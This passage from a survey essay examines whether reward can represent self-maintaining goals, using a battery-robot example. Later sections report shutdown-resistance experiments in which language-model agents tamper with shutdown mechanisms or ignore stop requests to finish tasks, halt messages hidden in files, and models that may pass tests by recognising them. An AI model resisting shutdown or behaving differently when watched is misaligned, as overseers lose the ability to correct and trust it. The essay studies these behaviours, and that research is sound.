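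Suppose the battery robot has 20 units of charge and 2 bits of empowerment, with a patch of samples 25 steps away and a charger 10 steps away. The agent predicts that it would run flat on the way to the samples, so that plan has a valence of −2. It would reach the charger with 10 units left and could then fill its battery. If a full battery gives it 4 bits, this plan has a valence of +2. The agent goes to the charger, although nobody has rewarded charge or penalised death.

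It is easy to write a reward for a single plan. All plans start from the same state, so the plan that gains the most empowerment also ends with the most. A reward equal to the final empowerment, with 0 at every earlier step, therefore ranks plans in the same order as their gains. Rewarding the gain at each step also gives this order, because the intermediate values cancel, as the intermediate drives did in undiscounted drive reduction. A plan that falls from 2 bits to 1 before rising to 4 ties with one that rises steadily from 2 to 4.

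If the agent eventually dies, its gains and losses in empowerment over its whole life add up to minus the empowerment it started with, however long it lived. Total valence therefore can't be used to favour a longer life over a shorter one. Valence works as a rule for choosing the next plan, but a designer who wants to rank whole lives has to add up the empowerment itself over each life.

In the comments on *Reward is not necessary*, an online post about Ringstrom's paper, one participant argues that this sum can't serve as a utility either, because empowerment added up over time is not a sensible quantity of information. But the Markov Reward Theorem requires only that the total rank policies as the goal does, so the total need not be a sensible quantity of information. Another comment more usefully distinguishes denying that an agent needs reward from denying that an ideal agent maximises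 expected utility. Ringstrom's agent is relevant to the first claim because it operates without a reward signal. It doesn't refute Sutton's hypothesis, under which the matching reward may be only a mathematical description that the agent never uses.

The post also quotes Ringstrom's argument that some processes do not accumulate as rewards do. In some video games, a player can carry at most 999 coins, whereas a reward for coins grows without limit. Ringstrom treats the number of coins as a state with a ceiling, and the agent can also use the coins in later tasks. This is a good reason to put the coins in the state, but not to give up reward. The battery robot's charge also has a ceiling, of 100, and the rewards for regulation depend on that charge.

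Ringstrom's later workshop abstract, *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, gives the different reason that the control problems of an open-ended agent are too complex for reward maximisation. They may be too complex even if every such agent has a matching reward, much as a chess position may have a best move that no player can find.

### Preferred observations and varied lives

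Two other approaches derive motivation from a general formula. In *active inference*, an agent has a model of the observations it should expect, and acts to bring them about. According to *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025), the agent scores a policy well if it is likely to produce the preferred observations and to teach the agent something about the hidden state of the world.

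The first part of the score works as a reward, though it isn't called one. If the robot's model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a gauge reading of 60 and 0.01 to a reading of 40, the logarithms are −2.3 and −4.6, so the robot prefers 60. Whoever chose the preferred readings set that standard, and Kiefer accepts that in practice these preferences work much like a hand-made reward. The second part is a bonus for changing the agent's beliefs, and a designer who knows the agent's model can use the agent's history to compute how much each observation changes them.

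The probabilities might instead come from the states the system usually occupies. But López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that pendulums, power grids and candles may all have descriptions of this kind. We can't tell from such a description which of them produce their own boundaries, so we can't tell which maintain themselves in the way an organism does.

*Occupancy maximisation* reverses the usual relation between reward and exploration. The agent's aim is to take as many different paths through actions and states as it can, and it values food and safety only because death would end the variety. Kiefer gives the total reward for a path as

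R = −Σ γᵗ log [π(aₜ | sₜ)^α · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)^β]

where P is the probability of the next state, and α and β weight the variety of actions and of outcomes. The less likely an action or outcome was, the more the agent earns.

Unlike an ordinary reward, this one contains the policy π. Suppose the robot has one choice, between two equally good chargers, and only the variety of actions counts. Always going left or always going right earns 0, because the action is certain, while choosing by a fair coin toss earns 1 bit. Under a reward that depends only on what happened, the coin toss must earn the average of the two fixed choices, so it can't beat both. The goal therefore violates the independence axiom, and no reward on the original histories matches it.

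A designer can fix this without changing how the robot moves, by moving the boundary between agent and environment. The robot's action becomes the choice of a coin, which can have any bias, and the coin itself becomes part of the environment. Each action then has a fixed variety of possible outcomes, so the reward can depend on that variety.

Occupancy maximisation relies on that line in another way. In the formal model, a dead robot still issues commands. If it tosses a coin between "gather" and "recharge" at every step, it earns 1 bit per step for the variety of its actions, just as a living robot would. The robot therefore has a reason to stay alive only if the designer stipulates that a dead robot has no choice of action. Kiefer similarly objects that the agent's apparently purposeful behaviour depends on a "survival instinct" hidden in the division of the system into actions and states.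 Empowerment avoids this problem, because commands that change nothing add no empowerment.

### Controllers that last longer

All these formulas still specify what the agent should seek. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) tries to produce purposeful behaviour without giving the controller any objective. An "artificial id" would decide whether an AI agent should continue, stop or change what it is doing, while a language model would work out how to do it. Shkolnikov has not built that combined system. The experiments test the preliminary claim that useful drives can arise in a controller too simple to reason.

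A simulated bacterium moves in a dish with two sources, one of which is food. A weak guidance command pushes it towards a rough estimate of the food's position, and a controller adds another push. The controller has only twenty parameters in the worlds where it can use sensors. Each controller has a clock that runs down, and the clock runs twenty times more slowly near food. When the clock runs out, the simulation picks a living controller at random and puts a mutated copy of it in the expired controller's body, which keeps its position and speed. Controllers that stay near food last longer, so they have more chances to be copied. Controllers never observe their clocks and receive no reward or score.

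In the first world, the guidance already brought the body near the food. Selection favoured an almost constant backward push that used no information from the sensors. The push slowed the body so much that its heading stopped changing, which left it just inside the feeding area. A hand-built controller that steered by the sensors did better, so selection had produced a solution that was easy to find but not the best one available.

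Shkolnikov then made the guidance out of date, so that a constant push no longer worked well. In a third world, after the controllers had learned to steer, either the left and right signals of the food sensor changed places or the food moved to the other source. Each condition had three runs of 2,048 lineages. The figures are the share of time spent near food towards the end of each run:

| Condition | Adapting populations | Comparison |
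|---|---|---|
| Outdated guidance | 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856 | 0.405 for the best constant push; 0.674 for a hand-built controller |
| Food sensor reversed | Above 0.405 in all three runs | Below 0.01 for populations that no longer adapted |
| Food moved to the other source | 0.802, 0.540 and 0.715 | 0.433, 0.173 and 0.198 for populations that no longer adapted |

These differences are large, but the evidence is limited. Lineages in the same run share a world and a stream of random numbers, so Shkolnikov counts three independent results per condition rather than thousands. Populations recovered reliably from the reversed sensor only when mutation size could evolve. With one fixed size, they stayed near zero in all three runs, and with another they reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048. Shkolnikov's controls also don't include a learner rewarded for being near food, which might have adapted just as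 well.

Such a reward is easy to write. A controller that spends a fraction f of its time near food lasts 1/(1 − 0.95f) times as long as one that never goes there, or 1.9 times as long for f = 0.5 and 20 times for f = 1. A reward of 1 for every step in control of the body therefore ranks controllers by how long they last, and is the same as the earlier reward for every step alive. No controller receives this reward, but the representational reading of the hypothesis doesn't require one to. The first world also shows that selection need not maximise the reward, because selection can stop at a controller that is merely better than its rivals.

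Shkolnikov concedes that persistence is a fitness criterion for the population, and claims only that the controller receives no objective. The programmer set that criterion by choosing which source slows the clock. When the food moved, the populations followed it, and they would presumably have followed anything else that slowed the clock, even something harmful to a real bacterium.

It is also unclear what maintains itself in this experiment, since the controllers expire and the body can't die. Shkolnikov attributes agency to the whole process, which includes a changing population and its lasting bodies, and says that the results do not establish self-preservation by an individual controller. A reward for that process would have to count the survival of the population, which can continue even if every controller now in it is lost.

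### Where the standard of success comes from

In the simulated dish, food matters because a programmer made it slow the clock, but nature has no programmer. Hamidi and Deacon trace a regress from rewards to set points to evolution. The regress can't end with evolution either, because evolution presupposes things that already survive and replicate.

Hamidi and Deacon try to end this regress with thermodynamics. Organised matter tends to decay, so anything that stays organised must do work to prevent this. Doing that work is not enough to make something an agent, since a candle flame also keeps its form by burning fuel. But the flame does nothing to preserve the conditions it needs, and burns until they are gone. Hamidi and Deacon want a system that maintains the conditions it needs and produces its own limits.

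Their model is *autogenesis*, which couples two chemical processes. In the first, molecules help to produce one another, so their number grows rapidly until the ingredients are used up. In the second, molecules assemble themselves into a container. Each process would stop without the other. But the first process also makes the material for the container, so a container tends to form where the reactions are fastest. The container keeps the molecules together and stops them from using up their ingredients. If it breaks, the reactions can rebuild it.

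The relation between the two processes lasts through this cycle of damage and repair, even though any particular molecule can be replaced. Hamidi and Deacon regard the result as a minimal agent that can succeed or fail at persisting by its own standard. They consider such a process necessary but not sufficient for a full theory of agency, and they do not claim to have found one in a brain.

The older theory of *autopoiesis* treated goals differently. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced it in the early 1970s, with the cell as their simplest example of a self-producing system (García-Valdecasas, 2021, *On the naturalisation of teleology*). They called such systems "purposeless" because they thought that purposes belong to an observer's description. This original version suits the reward hypothesis well, because if a goal is only a way of describing a system, a reward function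 that fits the system's behaviour may be as good a description as any other.

Varela later changed his mind and argued, in a posthumous article with Andreas Weber, that living things have purposes of their own. García-Valdecasas doubts that self-production is enough to establish this. Some lifeless chemical reactions fit the definition of autopoiesis, and the theory doesn't identify anyone for whose benefit the system works. García-Valdecasas prefers teleodynamics, which, like autogenesis, links processes so that each restrains the other's tendency to exhaust itself.

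*Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama) says more about how a system could set a standard for itself. It explains the heart's function by the body's present organisation, whereas the more common view is that the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did. The liver, lungs and veins need the heart to pump to keep going, and the heart needs them. This dependence also determines how fast the heart should beat. A heart that beats too slowly is failing by a standard the rest of the body supplies, whatever its evolutionary history.

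By this test, the battery robot has no standard of its own. Its wheels and casing last just as well after the battery goes flat, because their existence never depended on the charge, whereas a starved cell falls apart. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish thermostats from cells in a similar way. Both return to a preferred state after a disturbance, but the thermostat's user chose that state, while the cell's norms come from its own organisation.

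Barandiaran and Rama do allow that machines might maintain themselves. They argue that habits can maintain themselves too, since using a habit strengthens the structures that make it possible. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but a large web of habits that support one another can have conditions for its own survival. A robot that can't make its own wheels might still develop such a web, and could then maintain itself by maintaining the web.

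### What a matching reward doesn't explain

A defender of the reward hypothesis can accept much of this, since the origin of a goal doesn't affect whether a reward can represent it. Hamidi and Deacon say they are not contesting the hypothesis on its own terms, although they make arguments about its axioms.

The published reviews of Keramati and Gutkin's paper on drive reduction contain an early form of this dispute. One reviewer found it almost self-evident that one could apply the mathematics of optimal control to homeostasis, and thought the deeper challenge was explaining why homeostasis should give rise to optimal control. Keramati and Gutkin replied to another reviewer that a set point and the point where a dynamical system settles are two descriptions of the same thing.

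Suppose a battery loses a tenth of its charge at each step and a solar panel adds six units each time. The charge settles at 60, because at that level the loss equals the gain. From any other level, the distance from 60 shrinks by a tenth at each step. Nobody wrote 60 into the system as a target, but an observer can still call the distance from 60 a drive and define a reward for reducing it.

This supports the defender's point that a reward can fit a system that never received one. But it also supports the critics, because a reward fits the battery and panel even though they have no goal. Fitting a reward to a cell therefore can't show that the cell differs from the battery. Theories of self-production are attempts to explain that difference.

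### A new battery and a power cable

The dispute has practical consequences when the robot's body changes. Suppose a technician fits a new battery that is damaged whenever its charge is above 50. A robot with a fixed set point of 60 still recharges at 55 or below, which keeps its charge between 55 and 64 and steadily ruins the battery. The reward still expresses the designer's goal, but that goal is now bad for the robot. For Hamidi and Deacon, this is the problem with borrowed norms, since nothing in the robot's own organisation ties the number 60 to its survival.

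The defender can reply that the designer chose the wrong goal. If the set point was only a means to survival, the reward should have been the penalty for death. If a robot with that reward learns about the damage before the battery fails, it can switch to recharging at 40 or below, which keeps its charge between 40 and 49. This changes its policy but not its reward function. A robot that seeks empowerment could adapt in the same way if a damaged battery would let it reach fewer places.

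If the technician removes the battery and powers the robot through a cable, the robot moves and gathers as before, but its charge is 0. The set-point reward is then −60 at every step, and the robot counts as dead under the survival reward because the designer defined death as a charge of 0. A robot that foresaw this would avoid the technician. Empowerment does better because a robot on a cable can still reach many places, though the designer may have to revise the list of actions and sensors if the technician changes those too.

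The designer can redefine "alive" as having power from any source. That covers the cable, but the definition would need revising again if the program later moved to another machine or the body were divided between two robots. According to Barandiaran and Rama, a system that produced itself would need no such revision. If its parts came to depend on the cable for their own upkeep, a cut cable would be a failure and an empty battery would not, without anyone having to specify this.

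However, this account defines failure for the old organisation and for the new one without settling whether the robot should accept the change. Before the technician arrives, a charge of 0 means death, but after the change it doesn't matter. If the robot can compare a life in which it accepts the cable with one in which it refuses, and its preferences satisfy the axioms, a single reward can represent them, using a definition of "alive" that depends on the body. If it has no preference about the cable until it has become a different kind of machine, it has one goal before the change and another after it. Each goal may have a matching reward, but neither reward determines when the robot should exchange the first goal for the second.

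## Judging whether a finished agent aims to maintain itself

Suppose someone buys a second-hand robot whose reward function is missing. The robot recharges before its battery runs low and backs away from anyone who reaches for its off switch. This behaviour is consistent with a final goal of survival, but a robot built to collect cans would behave the same way, because it can't collect any more cans once it is off. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent is an extreme case, because in some environments it acts exactly like a survival agent.

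Christopher Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, distinguishes two kinds of agent by their rewards. One maximises the expected discounted sum of a reward of 1 for each step it is alive. The other maximises the sum of some other reward, which it can collect only while it is alive. Both are reward maximisers, so anyone judging a finished agent has to find out which reward it maximises. Altman argues that the two kinds behave alike in most environments, so an outside observer can't reliably tell them apart.

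The robot's origin may not settle the matter either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that self-preservation will mainly arise as an instrumental goal, but adds that people may also build it in on purpose, sometimes just because they want a more human-like companion.

### A task that ends

The buyer can learn more by choosing an environment where staying on serves no other goal. Suppose the robot has a task that gives a reward of 10 and ends at step 5. After that, each step of staying on gives a reward of −1, while being off is worth 0. Let v be the value that the robot places on each step of staying on for its own sake. Staying on for n more steps is worth n(v − 1), so the robot should stay on if v is above 1 and turn off if v is below 1.

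| Value of each step of life (v) | Someone tries to stop it at step 1 | The task has ended |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Resists, because it would lose 10 | Stops, because each step would cost it 1 |
| 0.5 | Resists | Stops, because each step would cost it 0.5 |
| 2 | Resists | Stays, because each step gains it 1 |

The three robots are indistinguishable at step 1, but after step 5 only the last one stays on. The middle robot also has survival as a final goal, but doesn't value it enough to accept a penalty of 1 per step. The buyer can detect weaker survival goals by lowering the penalty. At 0.1 per step, the middle robot would stay on too.

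Another way to detect a weak survival goal is to give the robot a task that destroys it. Suppose finishing the task earns a reward of 10, whereas refusing lets the robot run for n more steps without penalty. A robot that doesn't discount refuses if nv, the total value it places on those steps, is more than 10, so with 1,000 steps the test detects any v above 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, even running forever is worth only as much as ten undiscounted steps, so the robot refuses only if v is above 1.

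Both tests depend on what the robot believes. If it thinks that each further step has a 20% chance of bringing a new job worth 10, it gains 2 on average and loses 1 by staying on for a step, so it will stay even if v is 0. A robot that learned its habits where staying on was always rewarded might also stay, without valuing anything about it. The tests can also miss a robot that does aim to survive. If it expects its owner to restart it if it stops and scrap it if it doesn't, it has a reason to stop in order to survive.

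Altman tries to avoid such tests by looking for signs of the goal in the statistics of an agent's movements. In the main experiment, simulated agents moved around a ten-by-ten grid containing a goal and a shutdown trap. Some maximised their time alive and others maximised a task reward. A program fitted a statistical model with eight hidden units to records of 100 steps each, then measured how strongly one half of the units depended on the other. The model uses mathematics from quantum mechanics but runs on an ordinary computer. Altman predicted stronger dependence in the agents that maximised time alive, and reports that this measure, together with some additional checks, classified every agent correctly.

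The method was much less reliable elsewhere. It wrongly flagged 40% to 75% of the records from agents that mimicked survival-seekers. The difference between the two main classes nearly vanished on a fifty-by-fifty grid and had the wrong sign in a one-dimensional corridor. The method also can't, even in principle, separate agents that behave identically, because the program computes its measure only from the record of what an agent did. It can still detect differences in behaviour that an observer would miss.

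### One behaviour, several rewards

The battery robot shows that many rewards can fit the same behaviour. Over an endless run, the rule "recharge at 55 or below, otherwise gather" earns the highest possible average reward under at least three different rewards: 1 for each step alive, 1 for each sample, and minus the distance of the charge from 60. Under this rule, the robot never dies, and it gathers on nine steps out of ten, which is the most its battery can sustain.

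The rule is also best for regulation, though this is less obvious. Recharging adds nine units and gathering removes one, so except near the upper limit, either action lowers the last digit of the charge by one (with 9 following 0). Over any ten steps, the charge therefore takes every last digit once. It stays closest to 60 by keeping between 55 and 64, which gives an average distance of 2.5.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe the problem as famously underspecified, even when the observer knows the environment, as researchers usually assume. For example, a reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal.

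Testing the robot in new environments can rule out some candidate rewards. Once the field has no samples left, the reward for samples gives the robot no reason to recharge. If the robot is sitting on a charger at a safe 100, only the regulation reward gives it a reason to leave. But the buyer can run only a limited number of tests, and they can't distinguish between two rewards that differ only in untested situations.

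### An agent as a machine and a problem

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, build this freedom into their definition of an agent. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process.) They begin with a machine that receives inputs, changes its internal state and produces outputs. An observer then proposes a decision problem, with its own hidden states and rewards, and assigns a belief to each internal state of the machine. A belief is a set of probabilities for the hidden states. The machine counts as solving the problem if two conditions hold:

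- Whenever an input arrives, the assigned belief changes as Bayes's theorem requires.
- The output is always the best action for the current belief.

An agent, on this definition, is the machine together with the problem.

Suppose the battery robot has no gauge, and its controller counts steps from a full charge. An observer can interpret a count of 30 as certainty that the charge is 70. At a count of 45 (a believed charge of 55), the controller recharges the battery and sets the count back to 36 (a believed charge of 64). The beliefs change correctly for a battery that loses one unit per step, and the actions are the best ones for a reward of minus the distance from 60. This interpretation remains consistent even if the real battery leaks, because Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to fit only the model that the observer attributes to the machine, which may be wrong about the world.

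The hidden states and rewards don't have to exist physically, and the machine never observes the rewards. The buyer therefore doesn't need to find a reward signal in the robot before interpreting it as a reward maximiser, as the representational reading of Sutton's hypothesis allows. But the battery doesn't have to exist either. If the controller were running on a workbench with nothing attached, an observer could still pair it with a problem in which it keeps a robot alive. To attribute a goal of *self*-maintenance, the observer therefore also has to claim that what the machine keeps going in the imagined problem is the machine itself.

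The same controller can also belong to more than one agent. Pairing it with a problem that rewards survival gives a different agent from pairing it with one that rewards a charge near 60, and the definition provides no basis for choosing between them. The definition is still strict in requiring exact updating and the best action every time, which few real systems manage. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these assumptions for precision and not as a realistic account of living organisms.

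### Goals that fit everything

McGregor and colleagues let the observer choose both the goal and the environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. The goal in their framework is always to maximise the probability that some event, called success, happens at least once. They show that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, and that every deterministic system has one under which its actual behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. The observer constructs this second interpretation by assuming the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible.

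On this construction, a robot that drives off a cliff pursues its goal perfectly. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an interpretation would often be useful, but their framework cannot yet rank interpretations. They suspect that the limits on an agent's memory and reasoning could provide a way to do so.

One of their examples shows how an observer who is wrong about an agent's goal can also be wrong about its beliefs. An agent either succeeds at the first step and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell which environment it is in, but X is nine times as likely. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring a first. A second success is worth nothing to the agent, so it should choose B. An observer who thought the agent wanted as many successes as possible would infer that it believed it was probably in Y. The buyer faces a similar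 problem with a robot that stays on after its task. The robot may value its life, or it may believe that more work is coming.

### What a regulator shows

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby argued that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a different version, which covers agents that regulate themselves as well as agents that regulate their surroundings. The observer first picks a *good set*, the joint states of agent and environment that count as acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has some part that agent and environment never leave once they are in it. This is close to Ashby's definition of survival as the stability of a set. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can attribute to such an agent beliefs about the environment that update consistently.

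Suppose the robot's gauge shows "low" at 50 or below and "high" above that, and the robot recharges on "low" and gathers on "high". If its charge starts at 55, it falls to 50, jumps to 59 and falls again, so it always stays between 50 and 59. An observer who uses only that range can validly interpret a robot in the "high" state as believing that its charge is between 51 and 59. An observer who uses the whole range from 1 to 100 can also validly interpret the same state as a belief that the charge is between 51 and 100.

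The beliefs may also be trivial. A doorstop satisfies the theorem even though its internal state doesn't change as it holds a door open. Virgo and colleagues therefore treat the good set as something the observer imposes. They suggest that biology might justify favouring one choice, since theories of self-production put an organism's self-maintenance above other goals. The good set could then be all the states in which the system still exists. However, a granite doorstop stays in that set for centuries without doing anything to stay there, so existence alone wouldn't distinguish it from a cell.

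From these results, the buyer can say that the robot's behaviour is consistent with a self-maintaining goal. If the buyer also makes assumptions about the robot's beliefs and its skill at choosing, a test can show that a rival goal doesn't fit the behaviour. The buyer can't conclude from behaviour alone that the robot has the goal independently of how it is described.

### Shutdown tests on language models

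In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen language models acting as agents a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism to finish the task. How often they did so depended on the model and on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown.

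These models had unfinished work, and a robot with unfinished work resists shutdown even when its v is 0. The instructions may also have been unclear about whether the task or the shutdown took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in an environment from Palisade Research, which ran those trials. The researchers traced the resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. The resistance vanished when they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown had priority.

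This is good evidence against a strong final goal of survival in that model, since one sentence about priorities probably wouldn't remove such a goal. The conclusion may not hold for other models. The post *shutdown resistance in reasoning models* compares increasingly forceful instructions, ending with one that puts shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but often didn't end it, so ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation.

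*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments of this kind and attributes the behaviour to systems pursuing goals with tools and situational awareness, not to survival instincts. This is the simplest explanation, but an experiment in which the agent always has something left to finish can't rule out that it also values survival.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, come closer to the test in which the task ends, because one of their six messages tells the agent that its task has been cancelled. They took recordings of agents partway through programming work, inserted a message and recorded the model's response. The work came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repair) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each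 source, inserting each of the six messages at each of ten positions, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a message came from their operator.

Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The rate was lowest for the cancellation message in all three. On SWE-chat it was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. One would expect this if the models resist in order to finish the task, since cancelling it leaves them nothing to finish. Staying on had no downside for the models, so even a slight preference for running would have been a reason to continue.

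The evidence is still limited. In a smaller set of trials without the signature check, a different message, announcing that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt, produced the lowest rate. It is also uncertain whether a model would treat the end of one session as its own end while other copies of it keep running.

Some refusals were probably due to doubt about who had sent the message. In 38.6% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the agent called the request suspicious, while in 22.0% it put the task first and in 5.4% it described the work as nearly finished. None of the main categories was a wish to keep running, though 23.9% of the responses gave no reason and 9.3% fell under "other". Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason doesn't establish a motive.

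They also hid the emergency-halt message in files and query results that the models read as part of their work, where the right response is to ignore it. The results for Terminal-Bench were as follows:

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a hidden message, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
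| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored many unsigned requests but complied with every request when it could check the signature, so its apparent resistance may have been caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever resisted, but it also stopped for most of the hidden messages. Its compliance may therefore reflect a readiness to follow any text, in which case it is weak evidence of whether the model would prefer to continue. Suspicion can't explain every case, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine.

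Another possible explanation is that the model is imitating stories that resemble its situation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to let people switch them off. None of these tests isolates that possibility. But the message about a human overseer and an emergency halt sounds the most like such a story, and on SWE-chat it met with less resistance than the plain request to stop (0.4% against 2.7%).

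In all of the trials with inserted messages, the model's goal came from its instructions. A model might also have acquired goals in training, but Biyani and colleagues leave tests of those to future work. They also did not test whether an agent would try to keep its operator from requesting a shutdown. Finally, a model that valued its survival might comply in order to pass if it recognised that it was in a test. When other language models judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, the average was 0.79 for SWE-chat and above 0.94 for both benchmarks.

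### Rewarding a means as an end

Someone who specifies a robot's goal from the start doesn't have to infer it later, but must decide whether to reward survival for its own sake. If survival is only a means to another goal, even a small reward for it can make the robot much worse at achieving that goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this for an example with three states, which for a robot could be waiting for a job, sitting on the charger and delivering samples.

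Suppose a waiting robot that tries to move on has a 1% chance at each step of reaching the charger. Each step on the charger gives a reward of −1, and the robot can stay there or go on to deliver samples. A delivery gives a reward of 20 and returns the robot to waiting. A robot that always tries to move on takes 102 steps per round on average and gets a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

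Suppose the designer, who knows that a charged robot is useful, changes the reward on the charger from −1 to 1. Moving on earns 21 per round, or about 0.21 per step, but staying on the charger earns 1 per step, so the robot stays there for ever and delivers nothing. Under the original reward, this behaviour loses 1 per step, the worst possible result. Even a reward of 0.2 on the charger, a hundredth of the reward for a delivery, would have been enough to keep the robot there.

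The example is so sensitive because the robot can't return often to the high-reward state but can stay as long as it likes in the state that leads there. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little of a state's long-term value into its reward has the same effect if the high reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

Designers can make this mistake unintentionally when they learn the reward from people's choices. Someone who prefers a charged robot to a flat one may care only about the samples that the charge makes possible, but a common learning method treats the choice as evidence about immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this method learns the long-term value of each state (plus a constant) instead of its reward. They suggest that this happened to an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward,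 which climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of using the ladder to reach a key.

The same mistake could lead an agent to preserve itself when its designer wants it to shut down. A learned reward may be positive for steps towards shutdown, and the agent may then keep running to collect more of it. This case is hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state example.

### End, means or time limit

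Rewarding survival as an end makes sense when the owner wants the robot to last, as with a space probe that nobody can repair or replace. But a robot rewarded this way also resists being stopped. In the task example, a robot with a v of 2 gains 1 for every step it stays on after step 5. If it could run for 1,000 more steps, it would give up almost 1,000 units of other reward to prevent a shutdown.

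If survival is only a means, the robot would give up at most 10 to prevent a shutdown before step 5, and nothing afterwards. But this limit disappears if the work never ends. Suppose a new task worth 20 arrives every ten steps. Over 1,000 steps, the tasks add 2,000 to the robot's total reward and staying on subtracts 1,000. A shutdown would therefore again reduce the total by 1,000, even though the robot doesn't value survival itself.

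A time limit is one way to remove that incentive, and Biyani and colleagues list time-bounded objectives among the proposals for making agents accept shutdown. The designer could give no reward for any task after step 5, but should keep the penalty for running, because otherwise the robot has no reason to prefer stopping to staying on. The robot also needs a clock, as it did for the goal of being alive at step 100.

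Even with the limit, the robot has an incentive to resist before step 5, and it has something to lose again each time the owner extends the limit. The robot may also be able to extend the limit itself. This would benefit a hedonistic agent, which scores the future by whatever goal it will have then, but not a realistic agent, whose present goal places no value on tasks after step 5.
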